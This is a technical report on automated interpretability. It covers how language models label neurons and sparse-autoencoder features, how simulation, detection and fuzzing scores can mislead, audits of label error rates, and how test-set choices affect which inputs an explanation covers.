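# Reporting coverage and uncertainty in machine-generated explanations of model internals

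## What do automated explanations of model internals say, and what do they leave out?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain, in ordinary words, what goes on inside another neural network. The explanations range from a phrase attached to a single component, such as "legal clauses", to a paragraph about what the network represents at one moment. Researchers want them because engineers specify only how a language model learns, and the training data largely determines what it learns. They want millions of these explanations, more than people could write. Most published explanations include only the description itself, so a reader usually cannot find out which texts anyone checked it against, what exceptions turned up, or how far to trust it.

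The target model is the network under study. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into long lists of numbers. An activation is any such number or list computed for a particular input. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists, so it has one activation per token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) follows the convention that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

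Neurons make awkward objects of explanation. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, a property called polysemanticity. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

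$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $f_i$ is the amount of that direction present, which is never negative. Each direction is a feature, and $f_i$ is the feature's activation. On any one token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied autoencoders with fewer than 60 features active at a time, in dictionaries of more than 100,000. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, which would make it easier to describe than a neuron. Neurons and features are labeled in much the same way, and this report uses "unit" for both.

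### The labelling pipeline of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI published the method that most later work builds on. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

1. Run the target model over a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, put the scale at 50,000 texts, of which the method keeps the twenty with the strongest activations.
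2. Show some of the strongest examples to the explainer, the model that writes the label. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, GPT-4 got five excerpts of 64 tokens, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and anything negative set to 0. It answers with a short phrase.
3. Give that phrase, without any activations, to a second model, the simulator (GPT-4 again). For each token of some new excerpts, the simulator predicts a number from 0 to 10.
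4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The correlation between the two is the label's score.

OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels, less than 1% of the total, scored 0.8 or higher, and the company wrote that the vast majority scored poorly. It also wrote that a label with a score of 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour "according to GPT-4", which is a narrower claim than accounting for the neuron's behaviour overall. The procedure uses the strongest activations both in the examples the explainer reads and in the scoring, where the usual test mixes five top excerpts with five random ones. The test includes top excerpts because neurons fire rarely, so a handful of purely random excerpts might contain almost nothing to predict.

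Later systems kept the same basic procedure but changed the units they explain and how they test the explanations. According to Zhang and Wang, the two dominant approaches today are OpenAI's and a cheaper one designed for the features of sparse autoencoders, from the research group EleutherAI.

### A feature that fires on "stop"

An automated explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't": the label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it omits "won't". The example goes back to the 2023 project, where Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later criticized the high score given to a label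 that matched every "stop", when the unit fired only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

Two ratios separate these errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, define them for a unit, a label and a set of test texts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that match the label and activate the unit}}{\text{texts that match the label}}$$

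$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that match the label and activate the unit}}{\text{texts that activate the unit}}$$

In an invented example, 1,000 texts each contain "stop" once. It follows "don't" in 60 of them, "won't" in 40, and neither in the other 900 (bus stops, people who stop for lunch). The feature fires only on the 100 texts where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" matches all 100, so its recall is 1.00, but it also matches the other 900, so its precision is 0.10. The explanation "stop after don't" has a precision of 1.00, since the feature fires on all 60 texts it matches, and a recall of 0.60, since it misses the other 40.

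An explainer can arrive at either label because it reads excerpts in which the unit fires. If every excerpt contains "stop", it may have no example where "stop" appears and the unit doesn't fire, so the broad label fits. If it reads only the strongest activations and those all follow "don't", it won't see the "won't" cases and can settle on the narrow label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of the unit's weaker activity, while examples spread evenly over the range of strengths can lead to labels too broad to be meaningful.

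### What the three common scores measure

The 2023 pipeline's simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens in the test. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance level. For example, the five tokens in "please don't stop it now" might have real activations of 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 would score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, reflecting uncertainty about whether "don't" counts, would score 0.61.

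In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and some whole texts, and picks out the texts on which the unit should fire, rather than making predictions token by token. Given the label "the word stop", it should accept "we won't stop here" and reject "the soup was cold". EleutherAI's original set-up tested each feature on fifty active texts (five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths) and twenty random inactive ones.

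Fuzzing again tests the label on single tokens. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens match the label. For a label that matches "stop" in "we won't stop here", marking "stop" is correct and marking "here" is wrong. EleutherAI first ran this test on seventy texts per feature. The feature was active in all seventy, and the marks were correct in fifty and wrong in twenty.

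Researchers have moved away from simulation in large part because it takes more compute. For 100 examples, Paulo and colleagues needed about 17,000 input tokens for detection and about 105,000 for the more efficient of two ways to run simulation.

Two common summary figures for detection and fuzzing are balanced accuracy and AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive examples that the scorer accepts and the share of negative examples that it rejects. AUROC uses graded ratings instead of verdicts. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher rating than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. If the scorer rates the positive example "we won't stop here" at 0.9 and the negative example "the soup was cold" at 0.1, that pair counts in the label's favour. When the answers are only yes or no, the two figures are equal. *Building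 Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC for detection.

The "stop" labels can be tested by detection, with an ideal scorer that applies each label exactly as written. The active texts are the 100 from the invented collection. The inactive texts are either random texts, none of which contains "stop", or texts that all contain "stop" without activating the feature.

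| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection, random inactive texts | Detection, inactive texts with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the inactive texts are chosen at random, the broad label scores the same as the correct one and higher than the narrow one, although the feature does not fire on nine in ten of the texts that the broad label matches. Fuzzing on active texts does not reveal the problem either. The feature fires on "stop" in all of those texts, so marks based on the broad label are all in the right place.

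Simulation very likely misses it too, because only the five random excerpts can show that a label is too broad. If one excerpt in a hundred contains a stray "stop", the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the broad label can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues explain the same problem with a different example.

So "the word stop" can pass all three tests, at least in their basic forms. EleutherAI, which designs such tests, has acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. One fix is to use harder counterexamples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports detection AUROC separately for random inactive texts and for inactive texts on which a similar feature fires, roughly the distinction between the last two columns of the table.

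### Readings and agents' reports

A label describes what a unit does across many inputs. A newer kind of explanation, the reading, describes the activations at one point in one input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models that answer free-form questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Readings can be much richer than labels, but they are harder to check because a single paragraph may contain half a dozen claims. For example, a reading taken at "stop" in "please don't stop the car" might state that a passenger is begging the driver to keep going and is frightened. The request is in the text. The fear may be in the activations,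 or the explainer may have invented it, but each claim is worded with equal confidence. A specific claim that its source does not support is called a confabulation.

The other new format is the report written by an agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments. The agent that Haklay, Prakash and colleagues describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) looks at its latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses about a component of the target model, picks the next experiments, and repeats until it settles on an answer. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. It produces a short description with a summary of the main evidence, which is more than a label offers. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) specifies before each experiment which result would refute its hypothesis,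 and the one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 next to the accuracy it measured on real activations. More experiments do not guarantee a better explanation, though, since Haklay and colleagues found that their agent did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

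### Coverage, failures and confidence

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the units of open models, has an entry similar to the running example, for a GPT-2 small feature that GPT-3.5 labelled "instances of the word 'stop' or its variations". Neuronpedia shows no test score or list of exceptions with this label, but it does show that the feature is active on 0.381% of tokens, or about one in 260. Forms of "stop" make up only a few words in every ten thousand of ordinary English, so the feature is probably active mostly on other tokens, perhaps weakly. The label may well be right about the strongest activations, but nothing next to it shows whether it also fits the rest.

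Another Neuronpedia entry, for a neuron in the same model, has two labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5's label mentions a specific NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. Both labels carry the note "No Scores". One of them could be wrong, or each could describe a different part of what a polysemantic neuron does, and a reader cannot tell which.

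A bare label leaves three things open, and they are easy to run together.

Coverage is the range of inputs and activation strengths on which an explanation was tested, and the share of the unit's behaviour it accounts for within that range. For the explanation "the word stop", under the 2023 procedure, the range might be ten short excerpts of web text, five chosen because they activated the unit most strongly. In that case, nobody has tested the explanation on computer code, French or weaker activations. This omission matters because such an explanation describes a correlation, and OpenAI warned that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test.

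Failures are the specific cases the explanation gets wrong. For the broad label these are the bus stops, and for the narrow label the "won't" cases. Even a short list of failures is useful. Someone who plans to use the feature as an alarm for pleas to continue needs to know about the bus stops, and knowing that the label is 80% accurate would hardly help them. An empty list means little without reported coverage, since ten excerpts with no stray "stop" could not have revealed this failure.

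Confidence is the probability that an explanation, or one claim in it, is correct. Assigning it requires first defining "correct", for example as precision and recall both above 0.9 on a stated kind of text. Confidence can vary independently of precision and recall. A researcher might be nearly certain that "the word stop" is wrong after testing it on thousands of varied texts, or be unsure of the correct label after testing it on only five.

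A single good score can't replace all of this. In the table, the broad label scores 1.00 or 0.50 depending on which inactive texts are in the test, so the score means little unless the reader knows how the test was built, which is information about coverage. The score also doesn't show how a label fails, because two labels with opposite faults can get the same score on the same test. Suppose 40 of every 100 inactive texts contain "stop". The broad label then accepts every active text and rejects 60% of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The narrow label accepts 60% of the active texts and rejects all the inactive ones, which also gives 0.80.

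A score of 0.8 is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on one sample, not an 80% chance that the label is right. To estimate that chance, someone would have to collect many labels that scored about 0.8, check them by a stricter standard, and count how many passed.

A high score may not reflect the label at all. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The wrongly marked examples had more marks than the correctly marked ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that ignores the label and only checks whether an example has the number of marks typical of the wrong ones reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The rule had to be given that typical number in advance, and Chen does not claim that the language models used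 the same trick or that published rankings of features are wrong. But because a rule can score this well without the label, a high score alone is little evidence that the label is good.

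## How often are confident automated labels wrong?

Readers would trust the highest-scoring labels most, so the error rate among those labels matters more than the average across all labels. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from the about 1,700 labels (roughly the top 0.6%) with a simulation score of 0.8 or higher. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of the test sentences that matched its label, and the label matched half of the sentences that made the neuron fire.

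Those figures are for an old explainer and target model. In a 2026 hand check of newer ones, 19 of 50 labels still failed, though labels could also fail for clarity or length.

### The 2023 audit

Testing a label requires deciding which texts it covers. Huang and colleagues treat each label as a set of words and phrases, so that "years between 2000 and 2003" means "2000", "2001" and so on. In their observational test, a label is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on everything in that set and on nothing else. The test has three steps:

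1. GPT-3.5 lists 20 words or phrases that fit the label and writes a sentence around each. Sentences that leave the neuron inactive lower the label's precision.
2. A search through a large body of text finds phrases that do activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each one fits the label. Phrases that don't fit lower the recall.
3. The researchers check the sentences by hand. They found over 95% valid and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

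Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's labels clearly contained information about their neurons, but they were much less accurate than a reader would expect from a score of 0.8. Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

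Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores were not better, as the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so the score may still separate good labels from bad over its full range. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) similarly reports that some neurons have very high correlation scores on top and random excerpts but fairly low F1.

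Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a stricter threshold could not raise their precision figure and might lower it. Their recall figure may be too harsh, because many of the missed activations could be weak, and OpenAI had claimed only that such labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to fire on weekdays without "on" before them. Another, labeled as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to big or major ones. The researchers read 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six that missed a neuron's response to opposites. In most of the other cases, the neuron fired on an unrelated but coherent concept, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

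A neuron may fire on years without the model using it to work out dates, so Huang and colleagues also ran an intervention test. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They take a neuron's activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the model gets the year from that neuron, the output should change to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, places and a few other concepts, which together cover 27% of the labels, and used 256 pairs of prompts per task. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the score of the matching label and swapped the activations of a growing share of them, from the top 1% up to all of them.

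On most tasks, swapping neurons picked by their labels changed the answer about as often as swapping neurons picked at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons picked by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words did far better than either, so influential neurons existed, but the labels did not identify them. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

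This is a serious problem for anyone using labels to choose which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the labels are wrong about when neurons fire. A label can correctly describe when a neuron fires even if that neuron is one of hundreds that contribute to the same computation. OpenAI had presented its labels as descriptions of correlations.

### What later explainers changed

Since 2023, researchers have changed what they label, which explainer models they use, and how they choose a label. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Transluce, 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues labelled all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained an explainer on labels that had scored well, had it write 25 candidates per neuron, and kept the one with the best simulation score. Most other groups now label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

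Stronger explainers write better labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of labels from Neuronpedia by asking a language model to write texts that fit each label and then checking whether the feature fired on them. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the default labels by GPT-4o-mini succeeded 21% and 28% of the time. Labels by GPT-5 succeeded 39% and 49% of the time, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. The gains were much smaller in Gemma-2-27B, and in one of its layers none of the three explainers reached 20%.

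One default label in that study was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to match it, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of 0. The feature seems to respond to the programming language Dart, since a text about Dart's core library activated it very strongly. The label named a related topic but was useless for predicting when the feature fires.

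A feature can have a high label score and still fail to fire on texts like those known to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on new texts that resemble their known activating examples. Eight features with label scores above 0.9 fired on none of the new texts, although for three of them the cause may be how the texts began. Some other features responded reliably and looked interpretable despite low label scores.

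### A hand check from 2026

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the research mentoring programme SPAR, checked the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, from a public set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. This one covers layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels with Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. To pass, a label had to meet five criteria:

- It accounts for most of the feature's activations.
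- It takes one or two brief sentences.
- It holds up on edge cases and weaker activations.
- It has clear boundaries.
- It mentions any clear effect the feature has on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these.

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists of tokens that miss the feature's response to paragraph breaks |
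| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | Input patterns, for a feature that anticipates a next word to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, where 14 would do |

The 38% failure rate depends on a strict definition of failure. Only two labels were plainly false. The three in the last row were correct but hard to use, and the rate is 32% without them. The sample is also small. If the 50 features were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 26% to 52%, but they were the first 50 in one layer of one small model, so they don't randomly sample any larger set.

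In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to train on Neuronpedia's labels but found that the labels vary substantially in reliability. They had a language model score how coherent a pattern the feature's top examples share, how specific the label is, and how consistently the examples support it, and they trained only on labels that scored well enough. A low coherence score suggests a problem with the feature itself. If a feature has no pattern, any label that names one is wrong however it is worded, and the correct output is "no clear pattern".

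Despite these errors, the labels can still be useful in bulk. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), classifiers that read only the text of Neuronpedia's labels sorted features into three categories (agency, event and world) better than chance. The true categories came from the features' activations. Someone searching thousands of labels for promising candidates can tolerate a higher error rate than someone relying on a single label.

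### How a pipeline produces a firm sentence from thin evidence

Many explainers are still given mainly the strongest activations. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up the Neuronpedia labels for 140 features and found that one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had written all of them from top-activating examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne observed that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier.

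*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations concern spacecraft. It also fires more weakly on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and on "enterprise" where the word refers to the aircraft carrier. An explainer given only the top examples would label the feature "spacecraft", and those examples would contain no evidence against that label.

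Even the images that activate a neuron most strongly can fit several labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-classifier neuron whose top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When the two labels were tested, the neuron's activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

The Transluce database shows how little a label's wording reveals about its score. For one Llama neuron, the explainer produced five candidate labels from the neuron's top-activating excerpts. One listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86. Another, about mentions of stability and reliability, scored 0.08. A third, about terms related to technical information, scored 0.01. All three are equally assertive, and a pipeline that generates only one label and doesn't test it could have published any of them.

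Some labeling prompts tell the model not to express doubt. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) show GPT-4o-mini up to five of a feature's top-activating samples and ask for one short sentence completing "this neuron activates for ...". Their guidelines include "be specific; no hedging". The same wording appears in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team.

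More than 30% of the 2023 labels contained the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly which texts a label like "pizza and related food items" covers. This is a good reason to want specific labels, but a specific label can still include doubt about whether it is right, as in "Possibly tokens ending in 'u', based on five examples". A ban on hedging removes the doubt along with the vagueness, so a reader can no longer tell a label that fits every example from one that fits three of the five.

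Batra and colleagues give each label an F1 score, which they call a proxy for confidence. The score comes from a short test that mixes held-out examples of the feature firing with random questions about images. The label "this neuron activates for facing direction relations", for instance, has an F1 of 0.8. Because random questions are easy to rule out, the score is a weak check on whether a label is too broad. The team also lightly reviewed the labels by hand and treated them as a qualitative check. Their main evidence comes from removing features and measuring what the model can no longer do.

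Other designs let the explainer express doubt. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), it must rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and it can answer "Uninterpretable". The prompt includes an "honesty rule" against inventing coherence: "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention." It also bans vague labels of the form "xxx-related", so a prompt can demand specific wording and still allow doubt. The explainer sees five top-activating excerpts and five drawn at random from the feature's other activations, because the paper found that top excerpts were often near copies of one another and led to overly literal labels. It also sees which output words the feature promotes or suppresses.

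Wider evidence doesn't require a longer explanation either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses one-sentence explanations but gives the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths. A sentence based on up to 30 varied examples is more likely to be right, although it still can't describe the examples it doesn't fit.

### Comparisons with human experts

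These error rates might reflect the difficulty of the task more than any weakness in the explainers. Choi and colleagues compared their labels with a person's. Four experts each described several neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores, also one of the authors, then described 100 random neurons. This expert saw the same top excerpts as the explainer and could test drafts on the simulator. The expert wrote about three labels per neuron, spending 3.6 minutes on each neuron, while the explainer wrote 25 labels per neuron and kept the best.

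On new excerpts, the automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and the automated label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The team had trained the simulator on labels from a similar explainer, which could favour the automated labels, so they repeated the comparison using an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator. The gap was then smaller, with averages of 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated label scored higher on 65 neurons.

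This is good evidence that a pipeline costing about five cents a neuron can predict strong activations as well as a skilled person who has the same excerpts and a few minutes. It doesn't show that either set of labels is correct, because the expert and the explainer both worked from top excerpts, and the scoring relied mostly on top excerpts too. A person who sees twenty excerpts that all contain "stop" will also write "the word stop". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't represent a neuron's full behaviour, and that a trained simulator may give higher scores to labels that people find harder to interpret.

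Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their human experts more freedom, letting them try their own prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model by raising or lowering a feature's activation to see how the output changed. The experts wrote labels to satisfy the five criteria. On 27 features, their labels scored 58% in detection and 59% in fuzzing, while Delphi's scored 85% and 79%. For one feature, the human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% in detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

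Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels are better and that the scorer handles their qualifications poorly. That is plausible for "so far", where the human label includes everything in Delphi's and more. It is less certain for the whole set, because they chose the criteria for judging the labels themselves. If they are right, though, Transluce's result is less convincing. Its expert was trying to get a high score from the simulator, and might have written different labels if asked for the most accurate ones. Running the 2023 observational test on both kinds of label would show more directly which is more accurate.

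*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports a newer comparison, also using automated metrics. People had already sorted related features into groups in 15 diagrams, each showing the features that contribute to a particular output, and GPT-5 mini did the same sorting. Given a description of a group, a language model picked the group's one member out of ten features 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for GPT-5 mini's groups of similar size. It recognized texts that activate the group about 82% of the time for both. A language model wrote the descriptions for both sets of groups, so the experiment compares how people and models sort features and provides little evidence about the accuracy of human labels.

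Having people rate the labels directly also has problems. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that raters who see only the top-activating inputs can judge at most recall, because they never see inputs that match the label but don't activate the unit. Its supplement adds that crowd workers may favour simple labels over complex ones that require specialist knowledge to assess.

People and automated methods also make different mistakes. In *DECODE* (2026), human experts and an automated baseline sorted 16,384 features into five categories, including "well explained" and "noisy activation". The baseline recognized 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and it misclassified 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The experts recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones. Each expert sorted only about 100 features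 by hand, and software extended those judgements to the rest, which considerably lowered the experts' overall results. The baseline's errors are still more dangerous for a reader of labels, because they make features without a clear meaning look well explained.

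## What does it take to say which inputs an explanation covers?

An explanation covers only the kinds of input on which someone tested it. Four choices determine those kinds: where the text comes from, how long each passage is, how strongly the unit fires in the active passages, and how the researchers pick the inactive ones. Each choice can change which explanation looks right.

### Text source

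*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration that the text source matters. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The researchers used final-layer activations at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. For each neuron they picked, they read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in a given collection.

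For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates and reported events, including Everton's talks about a new football stadium. The top sentences from the novels described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Three researchers who each saw only one collection would have written three different labels, all supported by good examples.

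Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions in activation space. There is no particular reason for a random direction to stand for anything, so a coherent set of top sentences is weak evidence that a unit has one meaning.

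Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and the four collections occupy regions different enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection therefore tend to be similar to each other, but different from the sentences furthest along that direction in another collection. Some patterns were real trends, but only within one collection. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a trend in which the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages. The researchers recommend testing on several datasets.

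*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may not be subject to the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and these should behave more consistently across contexts. The top prompts for its neurons also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. Two parts is a weak requirement, though, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. It did not study weaker activations. The paper gives a reason to expect a smaller problem in such neurons, but it did not test whether the problem is smaller.

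Whether a sparse autoencoder feature fires at all can depend on the source of the text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and an autoencoder with 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On text from the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired, though the typical label scored about the same on both collections. A label for a feature that fired only on the Pile might never apply to web text.

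### Passage length and activation strength

The share of features that never fired also fell, from 15% to 5%, when Paulo and colleagues considered longer passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder. Their explainer still read excerpts of only 32 tokens, and they expect it to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Changing the excerpt length made little difference to typical scores, so short excerpts probably weaken the explanations of particular features, which can't be identified from an average score.

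*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shortens each passage that activates a feature to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. Many features then stop firing on their own examples. The paper excludes every feature that fires on less than 90% of its shortened examples, along with features too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens. In autoencoders with a million features, these two filters remove 79% of the features. The filters are sensible for the experiment, but the results cover only the other 21%, which are relatively common features that need little context.

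The range of activation strengths matters both when the explainer reads its examples and when the scorer tests the label. For one feature in Paulo and colleagues' study, an explainer given only the strongest examples wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. When it was given examples from the whole range, its label also included zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.93 in detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

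More varied examples don't always help. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 in detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Sampling the whole range gave better labels on average over more than 500 features, but a pipeline could try both and keep the better label.

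Paulo and colleagues could see these differences only because their test drew ten active passages from each tenth of the activation range. A test on top examples alone would have hidden what the narrower labels miss among weaker activations. Such a test is still defensible because, as Atkinson and Feucht explain, a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and top excerpts let researchers check the method as if that problem were already solved. The resulting score applies to the strongest activations, and that range needs to appear next to it.

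### Inactive passages, and one design stated in full

The last choice is whether to pick inactive passages at random or for their similarity to active ones. Similar inactive passages are often called hard negatives, and they include passages on which a similar unit fires.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) is a good example of how to report all of these choices. The paper is mostly about a single dominant direction in activation space that distorts autoencoder evaluations. The labeling is a side experiment, but the appendices give nearly everything a reader needs to determine what the labels cover.

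| Choice | What the paper specifies |
|---|---|
| Text source | Wikipedia articles from outside the autoencoder's training sample, with separate articles for writing and testing labels, about 500,000 tokens each |
| Passage length | The target token and up to 32 tokens before it |
| Examples for the explainer | Up to 10 of the strongest, plus 5 from each quartile of the nonzero activations |
| Active test passages | Up to 50, from across the four quartiles |
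| Inactive test passages | Up to 50 random ones, and up to 50 on which a feature with a similar direction fires |
| Features | The 100 whose removal harms the model most, and 100 random active ones |

The separate articles matter because a label can fit the quirks of the examples that produced it. Leaving out the tokens that follow an activation loses nothing, because these language models process text from left to right, so later tokens can't affect it.

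Two language models took turns as explainer and scorer, and the experiment covered eight target models. For random features of standard autoencoders, the average AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the inactive passages were random and from 0.64 to 0.71 when they were similar to the active ones. So these labels often identify the general topic but are much less reliable for distinguishing active passages from similar inactive ones.

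The choice of comparison passages can also affect a paper's conclusions. The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder. With one of the explainers, this raised the average score for GPT-2's most influential features from 0.665 to 0.715 against random passages, but the score against similar passages did not improve (0.629 before, 0.619 after). The other explainer's labels improved on both tests, so the remedy may well help, but a reader who saw only the results for random passages would be too confident about it.

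### What a good test score means in ordinary text

Even this design overrepresents passages that activate the feature. They make up half of a test with 50 active and 50 random inactive passages, but they are rare in ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text they used.

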